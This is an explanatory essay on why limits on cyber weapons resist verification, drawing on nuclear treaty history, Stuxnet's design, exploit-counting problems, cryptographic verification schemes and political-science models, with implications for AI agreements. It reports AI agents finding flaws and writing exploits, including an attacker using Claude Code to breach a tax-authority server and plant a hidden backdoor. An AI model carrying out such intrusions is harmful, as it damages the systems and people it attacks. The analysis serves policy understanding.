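# Why limits on cyber weapons are so hard to verify, and what that implies for agreements on AI

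## What does it take to verify an arms limit, and what is a cyber weapon?

Arms control is cooperation between rival states to limit the weapons they hold or how they may use them. Since the 1960s governments have signed treaties that cap long-range nuclear missiles, ban biological weapons and oblige members to destroy chemical ones. No treaty limits the cyber weapons a state may hold, although the industrial-security consultant Langner, in *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013), counted roughly 30 countries with offensive cyber programmes. *Arms Control and Its Applicability to Cyberspace* (Reinhold and Reuter, 2024) describes two of the closest things to a limit, both weak. The Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control group of 42 states, added "intrusion software" to its list of sensitive goods in 2013, but each member decides for itself which exports to allow. A United Nations expert group recommended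 voluntary rules of conduct for cyberspace in 2015.

A government that gives up a weapon wants to know that its rival has given it up too. Nobody has worked out how to verify this for software, which its owner can copy in seconds and hide anywhere. States could restrict attacks instead of tools and rely on investigators to find out who broke the rule, or they could sign limits they cannot check and accept the risk of cheating. The problem is more pressing now that AI systems can do much of a hacker's work. Limits on AI itself may be easier to verify, however, because the most capable systems need great numbers of specialised chips in large data centres, where inspectors can count them.

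### How states check a treaty

Missile silos are the textbook case for verifying an arms limit. A silo is a concrete shaft in the ground with a heavy lid. It takes a long time to dig and never moves.

Verification starts with the treaty text, which defines a launcher and sets the permitted number. Each side then declares how many it has and where they are. The text and the declarations together form the baseline for later checks. Podvig and Woolf (2019), in *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control*, note that many of the early disputes between Washington and Moscow arose from vague treaty language rather than from satellite observations.

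The next step is monitoring, which means collecting information about what the other party does. A satellite can photograph silos, and analysts can compare the count with the declaration. Diplomats call satellites and a state's other remote sensors its "national technical means". The first US–Soviet agreements, in 1972, relied on these alone. But satellite photographs don't show how many warheads a missile in a silo carries, so the later treaties, START (1991) and New START (2010), let inspectors visit the bases and check. The two sides also exchanged data about their forces. Missiles on trucks needed separate provisions because they can move between satellite passes. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011) compares how the two treaties handled them.

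The next step is verification itself, which means judging from monitoring and other evidence whether a party is keeping the agreement. Under the nuclear treaties between the United States and Russia, no outside body ruled on compliance, so each government analysed the data and reached its own verdict. Podvig and Woolf stress that the verdict was nearly always a matter of judgement, because both the data and the treaty could be ambiguous. The two governments aimed to detect militarily significant cheating early enough to respond, and did not expect to catch every violation.

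The last step is responding to doubts about compliance. A government could raise them in a joint commission, where the other side could explain itself or fix the problem. If that failed, the government could leave the treaty.

Enforcement is separate from monitoring and verification, and it can fail even when both of those succeed. In the early 1980s the United States spotted a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The 1972 treaty on missile defences allowed such radars only on the edge of the country, facing outward, so the United States judged the site a violation and raised it in the commission in 1983. The Soviet Union first argued that the radar was for tracking objects in space, but eventually admitted the breach and returned to compliance. Thirty years later the United States declared that a Russian cruise missile violated the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range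 missiles. The two countries never resolved that dispute, and both withdrew from the treaty in 2019. Podvig and Woolf attribute the difference more to politics than to technical evidence. In the later case, they argue, the two governments no longer had enough interest in saving the treaty.

### Limits on holding and limits on using

Counting silos enforces a capability-based limit, which restricts what a state may develop, hold or transfer. A behaviour-based limit restricts what a state may do, whatever it holds. Chemical weapons have been subject to both. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned their use in war but not stockpiling. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, also banned stockpiles and created an international organisation to inspect them. In 2023 that organisation reported that its members had destroyed all their declared stockpiles.

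Capability-based and behaviour-based limits require different evidence. To check a capability-based limit, a state must see what is in its rival's arsenal in peacetime, which may let it catch a violation before any weapon is used. Checking a behaviour-based limit does not require this access. The evidence usually comes from the violation itself, and the victim must then work out what happened and who was responsible, which is called attribution in the cyber field.

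Several writers on cyber arms control lean towards rules on behaviour. *What does cyber arms control look like?* (Futter, 2020) finds it hard to see how states could control cyber weapons themselves, and suggests placing certain targets or actions off limits. The Stimson Center's *Reimagining Cyber Arms Control* also favours regulating behaviours and outcomes over technologies. Whether they are right depends a good deal on what a cyber weapon consists of.

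### The parts of a cyber operation

A cyber operation uses computer networks to spy on, disrupt or damage another party's systems. The National Academies' *Technical and Operational Considerations in Cyberattack and Cyberexploitation* compares it to breaking into a filing cabinet. The burglar needs a lock he can pick and a way to reach the cabinet, which is a different problem in a Washington office than on the International Space Station. The third part of the break-in is what he does with the papers once the drawer is open.

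Real operations have a few more parts:

- A **flaw** is a weakness in software, hardware or the way someone has set a system up. If those who could fix it do not know about it, it is a zero-day.
- An **exploit** is code that takes advantage of the flaw.
- **Access** is the route to the target: an internet connection, a USB stick, a bribed employee, a component altered before delivery.
- An **implant** is software that stays on the machine, hides, and keeps the way in open.
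- The **payload** does what the attacker came for, such as copying files, wiping disks or interfering with machinery.
- **Command infrastructure** means the servers and domain names through which attackers send instructions and receive data.
- **Operators** choose the target, test the tools and run the operation.

"Cyber capability" covers all of this, including people's skills. *Countering cyber proliferation* (DeSombre, Shires and colleagues, 2021) gives management and training the same standing as exploits and malware, and shows that private companies sell all of these to governments. It examines 129 zero-days that attackers had used since 2014, taken from a list kept by Google. Researchers had publicly tied 72 of them to a particular group. Of those 72, 14 were tied to commercial firms, more than to any single state.

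"Cyber weapon" is a narrower term and harder to define. Trey Herr's definition, in the Cyber Security and Policy Research Institute's *PrEP*, requires a means of spreading, one or more exploits, and a payload, combined by design to have destructive effects. Under this definition, the payload determines whether a tool is a weapon, because an espionage tool also needs a flaw and a way in. The National Academies point out that a victim who finds an intruder may be unable to tell whether it is there to spy or to attack. Reinhold and Reuter add that definitions based on purpose or damage work only after someone has used the tool, but a treaty meant to limit arsenals has to identify weapons before then.

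### Stuxnet

Stuxnet is the best-documented cyber weapon, and it shows how differently the parts of such a weapon behave. A Belarusian antivirus company found it in 2010. It was built to damage the centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders that enrich uranium, at Iran's Natanz plant, and US officials later described the operation to the *New York Times*. Falliere, O Murchu and Chien (2011) analyzed the code for the security firm Symantec in *W32 Stuxnet Dossier*, and Langner worked out what it would have done to the plant.

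| Part | In Stuxnet | Usable against other targets? |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws and exploits | Four Windows flaws without a patch, among others | Yes, on any vulnerable Windows computer |
| Access | USB sticks and the laptops of contractors | The method, yes |
| Implant | Code that hid itself, with stolen digital certificates to make it look legitimate | Mostly, until the certificates' issuer revoked them |
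| Payload | Commands to the plant's industrial controllers | No, though the techniques behind it were |
| Command infrastructure | Servers that received data and sent updates | Yes, until defenders blocked them |
| Operators | Perhaps five to ten core developers over six months, plus testers and managers | Yes |

Stuxnet's payload acted only on a very specific target. According to Falliere and colleagues, it first checked for one model of Siemens controller with a particular network module. It then counted the attached frequency converters, devices that set the speed of a motor, and continued only if it found at least 33 from two manufacturers, one in Finland and one in Tehran. It monitored the motors for about 13 days to confirm that they were running between 807 and 1,210 hertz before raising the frequency to 1,410 hertz for 15 minutes. In a later cycle it dropped the motors to 2 hertz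 and brought them back up. By late September 2010 Stuxnet had reached about 100,000 computers, about 40 per cent of them outside Iran, but the payload did nothing on machines without a matching controller attached.

An earlier version was tailored even more closely to its target. It shut valves to raise the gas pressure inside the centrifuges while replaying 21 seconds of normal sensor readings to the control room. Langner observes that changing the number of centrifuges per group would have made this attack useless, and that Iran did make such changes. He also concludes that the attackers must have tested their code on a working set of centrifuges with real uranium gas. That test rig was probably the most conspicuous part of the attackers' programme, and an inspector who found it would have taken it for nuclear equipment.

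The other parts of Stuxnet could be used against other targets. The Russian security firm Kaspersky found a worm from 2008, described in its *A Fanny Equation*, that used two of the same zero-days before Stuxnet did. Most of the infections Kaspersky could later observe were in Pakistan. Microsoft patched one of the two zero-days, a flaw in how Windows displays shortcut icons, in August 2010. Kaspersky's *Exploits* still ranked the flaw first by number of users attacked in 2016, when almost a quarter of users who encountered any exploit encountered one that used this flaw. Langner thinks the techniques for manipulating controllers can also be reused, because they abuse features that the manufacturer built in on purpose, which no quick patch can remove.

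The code that damaged machinery was specific to one plant, and the parts that could be used elsewhere did no damage by themselves. This complicates drafting a limit. A ban on destructive payloads would cover code that an attacker writes for a single target, perhaps shortly before using it. A ban on exploits would cover much more, including tools that spies, criminals and legitimate security testers all use.

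Even the damage Stuxnet did is hard to establish. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* notes that up to ten per cent of centrifuges of this type broke each year in normal operation, and that Iran's output of enriched uranium rose over the winter of 2009–10.

### Where AI comes in

The AI models discussed here are very large sets of numbers, called weights, that turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer or a piece of code. Developers train a model by running enormous quantities of text and other data through it and adjusting the weights after each batch, which takes thousands of chips and weeks or months. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, measured in FLOP. Running the finished model is called inference, and a single copy needs far less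 hardware than training did. An open-weight model is one whose weights the developer has published, so anyone with suitable hardware can download and run it. An agent is a model connected to tools such as a command line or a web browser, so that it can take a step, read the result and choose the next step without waiting for a person.

AI agents now find unknown flaws in widely used software, write exploits for them and carry out intrusions. MITRE's *Exploit Public-Facing Application*, an entry in a public catalogue of hacking methods, describes a breach in which the attacker had Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, exploit a server at Mexico's federal tax authority and plant a hidden means of control on its public website. The agent did the work of the operators in the list above. Defenders can use the same skill to find and patch flaws in their own systems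 before attackers exploit them. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) describes lasting advantages on each side: defenders shape the networks where attacks take place and can monitor them, while attackers choose the target and the moment and need to succeed only once.

AI systems and human hackers acquire their skills differently, which matters for verification. Hackers can learn their trade in any office, but training a leading model takes a building full of chips and a great deal of electricity. Such a facility is closer to a missile silo than anything in Stuxnet was, because it is large and hard to hide. The finished weights, however, fit on a few hard drives and can be concealed far more easily.

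## Why can cyber weapons not be counted, inspected or capped?

Suppose two rival governments sign a treaty that lets each hold 100 zero-day exploits. Exploits are a reasonable thing to limit because governments stockpile them and attackers can reuse them against many targets. As with a nuclear treaty, negotiators would define the unit, each side would declare what it has, inspectors would check the declaration, and a side over the limit would destroy its surplus.

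### Defining and declaring 100 exploits

The first problem is deciding what counts as one cyber weapon. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a web browser exploit, written by one of Anthropic's AI models, that chained four flaws together. Negotiators could count it as one exploit or as four. They would also have to decide whether attack code for two versions of the same product counts once or twice.

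Lawyers can settle such questions with counting rules, but two exploits that each count as one may differ greatly in military value. Experts can grade a flaw's technical severity fairly consistently. When Anthropic's security contractors reviewed 198 of the model's bug reports, they gave exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89 per cent of cases. But a severity rating describes what an attacker could do to a machine, while the exploit's military value depends on who owns the machine and what it controls. An exploit for an obscure industrial controller might be worthless against one country but decisive against another.

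Declarations pose a worse problem, because declaring an exploit can make it useless or spread it. A missile silo is as useful after a government declares it as before, but a rival that learns of an exploit can patch its own systems, warn the manufacturer, or keep quiet and use the flaw itself. In the last case, the treaty spreads the weapons it was supposed to limit. A government with 100 exploits that reads its rival's list of 100 others now knows 200. Borghard and Lonergan (2018) argue in *Why Are There No Cyber Arms Control Agreements?* that inspections carry the same danger, because they would show the inspecting state its rival's vulnerabilities and potential exploits, and so might violate the agreement they were meant to enforce.

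Even a vaguer declaration that names only the product, such as "one flaw in OpenBSD", an operating system known for its security, would reveal a lot, because searching a named product has become cheap. Carlini and colleagues ran their model about a thousand times on OpenBSD for less than $20,000. The runs produced several dozen findings, the most serious of which was a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash OpenBSD machines remotely. A rival's search might miss the declared flaw, but a government that knew there was something to find could afford to search much harder than Anthropic did.

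### Finding hidden stock and destroying the surplus

Inspectors would then have to check that neither side held more than it had declared. For *Challenges for Cyber Arms Control*, Reinhold, Pleil and Reuter (2023) asked specialists about verification, and one compared cyber weapons with chemical weapons. Most military chemical programmes have to make hundreds or thousands of tons of agent and fill it into munitions, which gives inspectors plenty to look for. The specialist said that "on the cyber side it could literally be one laptop".

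An inspector who found the laptop might not be able to tell what was on it, because an encrypted drive full of exploits looks the same as one full of photographs. The copies could also be on a rented server in a country that never signed the treaty. Burgers and Robinson (2018), in *Keep Dreaming*, add that a missile silo gives some warning of use because observers can see its hatch open. Preparing an exploit produces no comparable visible sign.

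Inspectors also cannot confirm that a cyber weapon has been destroyed. A government can cut up a missile in the open, where satellites can photograph the pieces. If it deletes an exploit file in front of inspectors, they learn only that this copy is gone. The government could easily have copied the file beforehand without changing the original, and the people who wrote the exploit still remember how it works.

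The only way to destroy an exploit so that a rival can check is to report the flaw to the manufacturer. The resulting patch is public, and it stops both hidden and declared copies of the exploit from working on any machine where it is installed. Many owners are slow to install patches, and attackers kept using Stuxnet's Windows shortcut flaw long after it was patched. Still, a treaty could require each side to report, say, ten flaws a year. Each side could confirm that the other had done so, but not how many flaws the other still held.

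### A stock that keeps changing

Exploits also stop working when the flaws they use are fixed, even if the government holding them does nothing. In 2026 Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing the same AI model, according to Anthropic. Any government with exploits for some of those flaws began to lose them as users installed the update. It may not have known in advance which ones it would lose, so a declaration of its exploits could become inaccurate within a day.

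Each side would therefore want the right to replace expired exploits, as nuclear powers replace ageing missiles. To do so, it would have to keep a research programme, which could also produce a surplus. With a capable AI model, a government could hold no exploits on the day of an inspection and have a stock of them by the end of the week. In one experiment by Carlini and colleagues, an older Anthropic model tried several hundred times to turn a set of known Firefox flaws into working exploits and succeeded twice. The newer model succeeded 181 times. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the newer model in the evening for a way to take over a machine remotely and had a complete exploit the next morning.

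### Can cryptography rescue the treaty?

Some of these failures arise because each side needs to prove something about its exploits without revealing them, a kind of problem cryptographers have worked on for decades.

Their simplest tool is a hash, a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. The same file always gives the same string, a tiny change to the file gives a completely different one, and nobody can feasibly work backwards from the string to the file. Someone can therefore publish a hash today and reveal the file later, and everyone can check that the file has not changed, which is called a commitment. Carlini and colleagues used commitments in April 2026. More than 99 per cent of the flaws they had found were still unpatched, so they published hashes of some of their documents and promised to release the documents when fixes were out.

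Under the treaty, each side could hand over 100 hashes instead of 100 descriptions. It would reveal nothing about its exploits and could not change its list later without being detected. That solves part of the declaration problem, provided the rival cannot guess what is in the files.

*ExTRUST* (Reinhold, Kuehn and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that lets states find out whether they hold the same flaws. Entries match only if both states describe a flaw in exactly the same way, so the system uses a standard format that gives the type of weakness, the affected product and the name of the faulty function in the code. In a first prototype, each state hashed its descriptions and put the hashes in a shared database. This made guessing a real danger, because a rival could generate likely descriptions by computer, hash them all and look for matches on its own machines, where nobody would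 notice. A slower hash function would only delay the attack.

Adding random text to each file before hashing would stop it. But then nobody could tell the hash of an exploit from the hash of a harmless file, so a government could fill its list with hashes of harmless files.

*Cheesecloth* (Cuéllar, Harris and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to prove that an exploit works while keeping it secret. The method uses zero-knowledge proofs, which convince another party that a claim is true without revealing the evidence for it. Software converts a program into a very large logical circuit that follows the program's run step by step and registers whether it does something unsafe, such as writing outside its allotted memory. The owner of an exploit feeds it in secretly, and the other party learns that some input triggers a flaw, but not what the input is. Cuéllar and colleagues used this method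 to prove that old versions of three pieces of software were vulnerable, including the encryption toolkit OpenSSL, whose Heartbleed flaw leaked private data.

So a government could prove that an entry on its list was a genuine exploit. But both sides would have to know which program and what class of flaw the proof was about. That reveals more than "one flaw in OpenBSD", and a rival could start looking for the flaw the same day.

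The final version of *ExTRUST* avoids the guessing problem by replacing the shared database with a joint calculation, in which the states' computers work together without any state seeing another's entries. Each state learns only which of its own flaws at least one other state also holds. Reinhold and colleagues reason that a government may prefer to have a flaw fixed if a rival already knows it, because an attack using the flaw may fail and the government's own systems are exposed. They estimated the running time with a random calculation of the same size. For five states with up to 500 flaws each, it took about half an hour, which is short by diplomatic standards.

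This might shrink stockpiles if governments took part honestly, but it would not help enforce a cap. The designers treat the size of a stockpile as a secret worth protecting, so the system adds dummy entries to every state's list to hide the number of real ones, which is the number the 100-exploit treaty limits.

Inspectors could instead spot-check the list by picking five of the 100 hashes at random and asking to see the files. The declaring side would give up those five exploits to show that its list was genuine. But a government that wants to cheat has little reason to list fake exploits, and would instead leave some of its real ones off the list. A hash or a proof can show that a state has a particular exploit, but verifying a cap also requires showing that it has no others, which means searching the places where they could be kept.

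### Four obstacles, and the one that matters most

Borghard and Lonergan, who were research fellows at the US Army's cyber institute at West Point, place the counting problem among four wider reasons for the lack of treaties.

Before rivals agree to limits, they want to know their rough relative strength so that they can judge whether the deal leaves them safe. They can compare numbers of warheads or quantities of poison gas, but not software that its owner can regenerate at will and that often works against only one target. Borghard and Lonergan suggest that skill would be a better measure of cyber power, but a treaty could hardly limit it, especially as governments do not employ all the skilled people. Computer Weekly's *Is a cyber arms control treaty out of reach?* uses a cap on the number of hackers working for American and Russian intelligence agencies as an example of how far-fetched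 numerical limits would be.

Negotiators also can't be sure what cyber weapons will be able to do. New hacking techniques can appear with little or no warning, so an agreement might be out of date before it is signed. New nuclear weapons took years to develop, and rivals could often watch this happen and adjust their agreements.

The third obstacle is monitoring, and the fourth is enforcement. A state that detects a violation must be confident about who committed it, persuade the other parties to the treaty, and choose a proportionate response, perhaps long after the event. It may then have no access to a suitable target in the violator's networks, and economic or military punishment is hard to justify when the damage was only virtual.

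Monitoring is the most serious of these obstacles, because nobody has found a way around it comparable to those for relative strength and invention. A complete ban makes relative strength less important, because both sides go down to zero, as they did with chemical weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention also covers new inventions, because it defines a chemical weapon by its purpose, so a new poison is banned without a new treaty. Enforcement is difficult under any arms agreement, as the collapse of the treaty on intermediate-range missiles showed.

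Full inspection would mean opening all of a government's networks to a foreign power, since someone could write malicious software on any of them. Borghard and Lonergan consider that unthinkable. Each side could instead rely on its own intelligence, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in 1972. But while a satellite can photograph a missile base from orbit, an intelligence agency has to break into a rival's servers to see the files on them. Defenders already struggle to tell spies from attackers, and an intruder checking compliance would look no different. If they assume the intruder is attacking, they may retaliate, which could cause the sort of crisis that arms control is supposed to prevent.

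The 1972 agreements dealt with the equivalent risk for satellites by forbidding each side to interfere with the other's. A similar clause for networks would require a government to leave foreign spies undisturbed inside its most sensitive systems. The spies would also need exploits to get in, so each side would have to use some of its quota of 100 exploits to check the other's compliance.

### What specialists see as the obstacles

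Reinhold and colleagues interviewed ten specialists from Germany, the United States and Switzerland online in December 2021 and January 2022. The interviews give some idea of how people who work on the subject rank these difficulties. Some of the specialists were academics in arms control or cybersecurity, and others were involved in making policy. The interviewers had a list of questions based on the existing literature but could depart from it. They kept the interviewees anonymous and sorted their answers into categories to see which obstacles came up.

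The interviewees named much the same obstacles as the literature. More than half mentioned the lack of an agreed definition of a cyber weapon, and some doubted that such weapons exist. They also pointed to the overlap between military and civilian uses, the difficulty of verification, the pace of technical change, and private ownership of most of the infrastructure. Definitions and political obstacles came up far more often than anything else. Reinhold and colleagues found the emphasis on political obstacles striking because academic writers had given less weight to governments' lack of interest in an agreement.

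The interviews suggest that political obstacles are hard to separate from the problem of verification. One specialist said governments are reluctant because they fear that rivals will cheat even "if they sign the treaty", leaving the honest party at a disadvantage. A government that could catch cheats would have less to fear. But the same specialist thought that governments were still exploring what cyber tools could do for them and would not want to give up the advantages, and better verification would not change that.

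Ten interviews are too few to settle the matter. *Towards a Peaceful Development of Cyberspace* (Reinhold, 2023), the dissertation that reprints the study, acknowledges that most of the interviewees came from political science and few from technical fields, which may have made them too pessimistic about technical solutions. Some had also written parts of the literature against which the researchers compared their answers, so the agreement between the two is weaker evidence than it seems. All the interviews took place before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The researchers concluded that controls on the technology will not work and that states should agree to ban certain actions instead.

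### Did nuclear arms control once look just as hopeless?

Maurer argues in The National Interest's *Why Cyber Arms Control Is Not a Lost Cause* (2018) that limits on nuclear weapons at first seemed just as impossible to verify. In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority to control or regulate uranium from the mine onwards, because American officials saw no other way to be sure of detecting violations. The Soviet Union rejected the proposal, and some observers predicted that arms control would never succeed.

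Better instruments made nuclear tests easier to detect over the following decades. In 1949 American aircraft with radiation sensors detected the first Soviet test. American and Soviet scientists concluded in 1958 that a network of seismographs, the instruments that record earthquakes, could detect underground explosions and show inspectors where to look. The seismographs of the time could easily miss small explosions, so the treaty of 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, but not underground. Later agreements provided for exchanges of geological data and visits to test sites, and computers made the seismic records easier to interpret. A global network of sensors now detects North Korea's tests.

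Satellites had a similar history. American engineers imagined them in 1946, but early attempts to send back television pictures produced only a blur. The CIA eventually got sharp photographs by parachuting canisters of film back to earth. The US government also had to create new agencies to run the satellites and interpret their photographs. Maurer argues that people made nuclear weapons verifiable through deliberate effort and might do the same for cyber weapons.

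Maurer is right that the pessimists of the 1940s were wrong, and that today's could be too. But the engineers he describes had physical signals to detect. A nuclear explosion shakes the ground and scatters radioactive particles, and bombers and missile bases are big enough to photograph from space. These signals existed before anyone had built instruments sensitive enough to pick them up from a distance. A stored exploit gives off no signal. Researchers may one day find another way to detect hidden exploits, but Maurer does not suggest one, and history alone is weak evidence that they will.

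Other critics of the pessimists compare cyber weapons to chemical weapons. Many of the ingredients of chemical weapons have ordinary industrial uses, yet detailed prohibitions, compulsory reporting and intrusive inspections have mostly worked. The comparison answers well the claim that civilian uses alone rule out arms control. It is weaker on concealment, because an exploit, unlike a military stockpile of nerve agent, does not need a factory. Some of these critics concede that monitoring who possesses cyber weapons would be nearly impossible. They want a treaty on cyber attacks instead, with an international body to investigate who carried them out. They think some agreement could work, but they would not expect the 100-exploit treaty to.

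The history of nuclear testing offers them some support. In 1963 negotiators could not verify a ban on all tests, so they banned the ones they could detect. The attack is the part of a cyber operation that others have the best chance of detecting.

### Limiting the supply

One existing type of capability-based limit applies to the trade in hacking tools, which governments can try to control even if they cannot count the tools other governments already hold. A sale involves a seller, a buyer and usually a contract, which authorities can use as a starting point.

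Export controls on encryption are a discouraging precedent for controls on cyber weapons. In the 1990s the United States treated strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export, but people got round the rules, as Burgers and Robinson recall. Philip Zimmermann published the full source code of his encryption program, PGP, as a book, which anyone abroad could scan and turn back into working software. Someone else printed encryption code on T-shirts. The rules also made little economic sense, because online shopping and banking depended on the same encryption. Burgers and Robinson expect controls on cyber weapons to fail in the same way, and to burden the security companies of any country that imposes them.

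The comparison is imperfect. Zimmermann wanted as many people as possible to have his program, and it worked just as well after publication. But an exploit loses much of its value when the manufacturer can read it, so sellers have their own reasons to restrict who gets it. That makes the exploit trade smaller and more secretive than the encryption trade, which may help governments limit sales but also makes illegal sales harder to spot.

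The members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control group, ran into the problem of defensive research soon after they added entries on intrusion software to their control list in 2013. They had tried to be careful, so the entries covered the products used to create, deliver and control intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not the software itself. Security researchers pointed out that they needed the same knowledge for defence. A researcher who finds a flaw often has to send the details, sometimes with a working exploit, to a manufacturer in another country. When the US Commerce Department proposed rules in 2015 to implement the entries, companies and researchers protested that they would need export licences for routine work. The department dropped the proposal, and American officials went back to the other members to renegotiate.

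In 2017 the members agreed to exempt vulnerability disclosure and cyber incident response. This removed much of the burden on researchers. It also requires licensing officials to judge why someone is sending an exploit abroad, since the code may be identical whether the recipient plans to fix the flaw or use it.

A newer effort, the Pall Mall Process, deals with companies that sell spyware and other intrusion tools. Britain and France launched it in 2024, and a group of states later signed a voluntary code of practice for overseeing and using such products. Cybersecurity Tech Accord's *International Cybersecurity Thermometer inches higher in 2026* (2026) cites an early study by the Economic Security Council of Ukraine and the Ukrainian parliament, which found little sign that any signatory had changed its behaviour. Spyware companies or their technical infrastructure were still present in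 seven of the signatory countries, including the United States, France and Germany. The study also projected that the market would triple by 2033.

The Tech Accord, a coalition of technology companies that includes Microsoft and Cisco, campaigns against the spyware trade, so it has an interest in the subject. The presence of a spyware company in a country is also a crude test, because a government could tighten its rules on what such firms sell, and to whom, without driving them out. The code was also still very new. But these caveats are not evidence that the code has worked, and a voluntary code gives the other signatories no way to check.

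Even a strict, well-enforced rule on sales would leave most of the problem unsolved. Commercial firms accounted for only about one in five of the zero-days that DeSombre and colleagues could trace to a particular group. A government that uses its own staff or AI model to find flaws has no supplier to regulate.

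## Why do some dual-use technologies get arms control and others not?

Governments have managed to limit other weapons besides chemical ones whose technology also has civilian uses. Treaties cover rockets, which can carry nuclear warheads or launch satellites, and enrichment plants, which can produce uranium for bombs or power stations. Political scientists have tried to explain why some technologies are not limited by looking at what inspectors would need to see and what else they would learn in the process.

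### What inspections give away

An arms race costs both sides money and may leave neither stronger. A treaty could preserve the same balance more cheaply, yet Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* counts only about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, slightly more than the number of wars between states. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that states refuse open inspections because the inspectors would learn too much. Inspectors checking a base for banned missiles, for example, would also learn how to attack it. The paper finds the usual explanation, that each side expects the other to cheat, incomplete because a state could prove its good faith by letting inspectors go wherever they liked.

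Monitoring therefore has to reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that it endangers that state. Put simply, a deal can exist only if

L(t) < S

Here t is the least transparency that would deter cheating, L(t) is the security a state loses by being that open, and S is what it saves by arming less. There is no deal if L(t) is greater than S, because even the least intrusive adequate inspection would then lose the state more than the deal saves it.

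This simplifies their model, a game in which one state may arm in secret while the other watches, round after round. In the model, t is the chance that monitoring catches an attempt to arm before it succeeds. Leaving out a discount for delayed payoffs, the first state has no reason to cheat if

[p + t(1 − p)] × S ≥ pG − k

where p is the chance that a secret attempt succeeds within one round, G is the advantage the new weapon would bring, and k is the cost of trying. The left side is the chance of discovery multiplied by the value of the deal, which a cheat would forfeit. (A successful attempt also counts as discovery, because the new weapon then becomes known.) The right side is the expected profit from cheating.

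In the full model, unlike the one-line version, security concerns prevent a deal when inspections would reveal so much that the monitoring state would rather attack or build up its own forces than honor it. S also includes the cost of any war that the arming might have provoked.

Some of the results are intuitive. A cap of 100 nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a complete ban, because a few hidden warheads would change the balance less. Warships should be easier to limit than equally powerful cyber weapons, because they are large and look different from civilian ships. A less obvious result is that if inspections revealed nothing except cheating, a deal would always be possible, however great the temptation to cheat.

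In an appendix, Coe and Vaynman show that their main results hold when both states can arm. They also show that without a deal, a state will refuse inspections even if its rival already knows it is arming, because openness would weaken it in a conflict. A state's secrecy is therefore poor evidence that it is hiding a weapon.

American officials misread Iraq's reasons for obstructing weapons inspectors. By 1996 Iraq had suspended its programmes to build nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, but it kept obstructing inspectors at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the security office that guarded him. It had reason to, since the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and the United States was trying to overthrow him. Many officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

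Coe and Vaynman find the same trade-off in the years between the world wars. The great powers limited battleships and aircraft carriers without inspections, because a battleship took years to build and spies or newspapers would notice it. Limits on armies and air forces would have required inspectors. Britain refused to admit them, partly because it did not want other countries to learn that its stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low.

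The third case is the Cold War. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections of Soviet missile facilities at any time and in any place, then concluded that it could not accept such inspections at home. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles became possible after negotiators narrowed the inspections. The Americans proposed access to a single missile factory, with a sensor that would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing technical details of the others. A zero-knowledge proof can similarly verify a claim about an exploit without revealing its details, but inspectors would still need to know where to look, as the negotiators of 1987 did.

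A neutral inspectorate that reported only whether a state was complying would, in principle, remove the trade-off. But both sides would have to trust it, and the CIA's use of the Iraq inspections gives states a reason not to.

### Distinguishability and integration

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, ask which technologies make this trade-off severe. They rate each technology on two scales.

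Distinguishability is how easily others can tell military uses of a technology from civilian ones. It determines how much monitoring a treaty needs, which is t in the condition above. Vaynman and Volpe judge it from four attributes:

- **Physical properties.** A battleship has heavy guns and armour that a cargo ship lacks. The nerve agent sarin and the industrial chemical ethylene glycol are both clear, colourless, odourless liquids.
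- **Development.** Some military goods need their own factories and methods, while others come off the same production line as civilian ones.
- **Deployment.** Armed forces may station and use a technology in ways that civilians do not, such as putting rockets in underground silos.
- **Speed of conversion.** The longer it takes to turn a civilian product into a weapon, the more time a rival has to notice.

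Integration is how widely a technology is used across armed forces and the economy. It determines how much an inspection reveals. Vaynman and Volpe judge integration by the range of a technology's uses and by its marginal cost, the cost of making and fielding one more unit, because cheap technologies spread. An inspector at a nuclear plant learns little about a country's tanks or aircraft, but an inspector at a drone factory might discover weaknesses that many of the country's military drones share, as well as trade secrets worth stealing. Vaynman and Volpe score military and civilian integration separately, and assume that governments worry about military secrets first.

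The two scales give four combinations:

| Military and civilian uses | Integration | Prediction | Episodes | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Low | Best prospects, with a wide choice of monitoring methods | 2 | Long-range missiles after 1970, early satellites |
| Hard to tell apart | Low | Some deals, with intrusive inspections or a narrow scope | 6 | Nuclear technology, chemical weapons |
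| Easy to tell apart | High | Some deals, which rely on each side's own intelligence or on restricted inspections | 16 | Warships, aircraft, armoured vehicles |
| Hard to tell apart | High | Almost no prospect of a deal | 5 | Cyber weapons, drones after 2006 |

The episodes come from a data set of 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to carry weapons. Five of the technologies changed enough over time to count twice, which makes 29 episodes. Vaynman and Volpe wrote a case study for each episode, covering the technology and any attempt to limit it.

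The last group, which they call a "dead zone", fits the prediction closely. Cyber weapons are in it because a bank's security staff need many of the same exploits and scanning tools as an attacker, and governments and companies everywhere use them. Drones joined the group in 2006, when the United States issued its first commercial drone licence and civilian models began to resemble military ones. Motor vehicles belong there because removing a bolted-on machine gun turns an armed pickup back into an ordinary truck. The other two are modern biotechnology and space technology after 1970. Of the five, only biotechnology has a treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no verification system.

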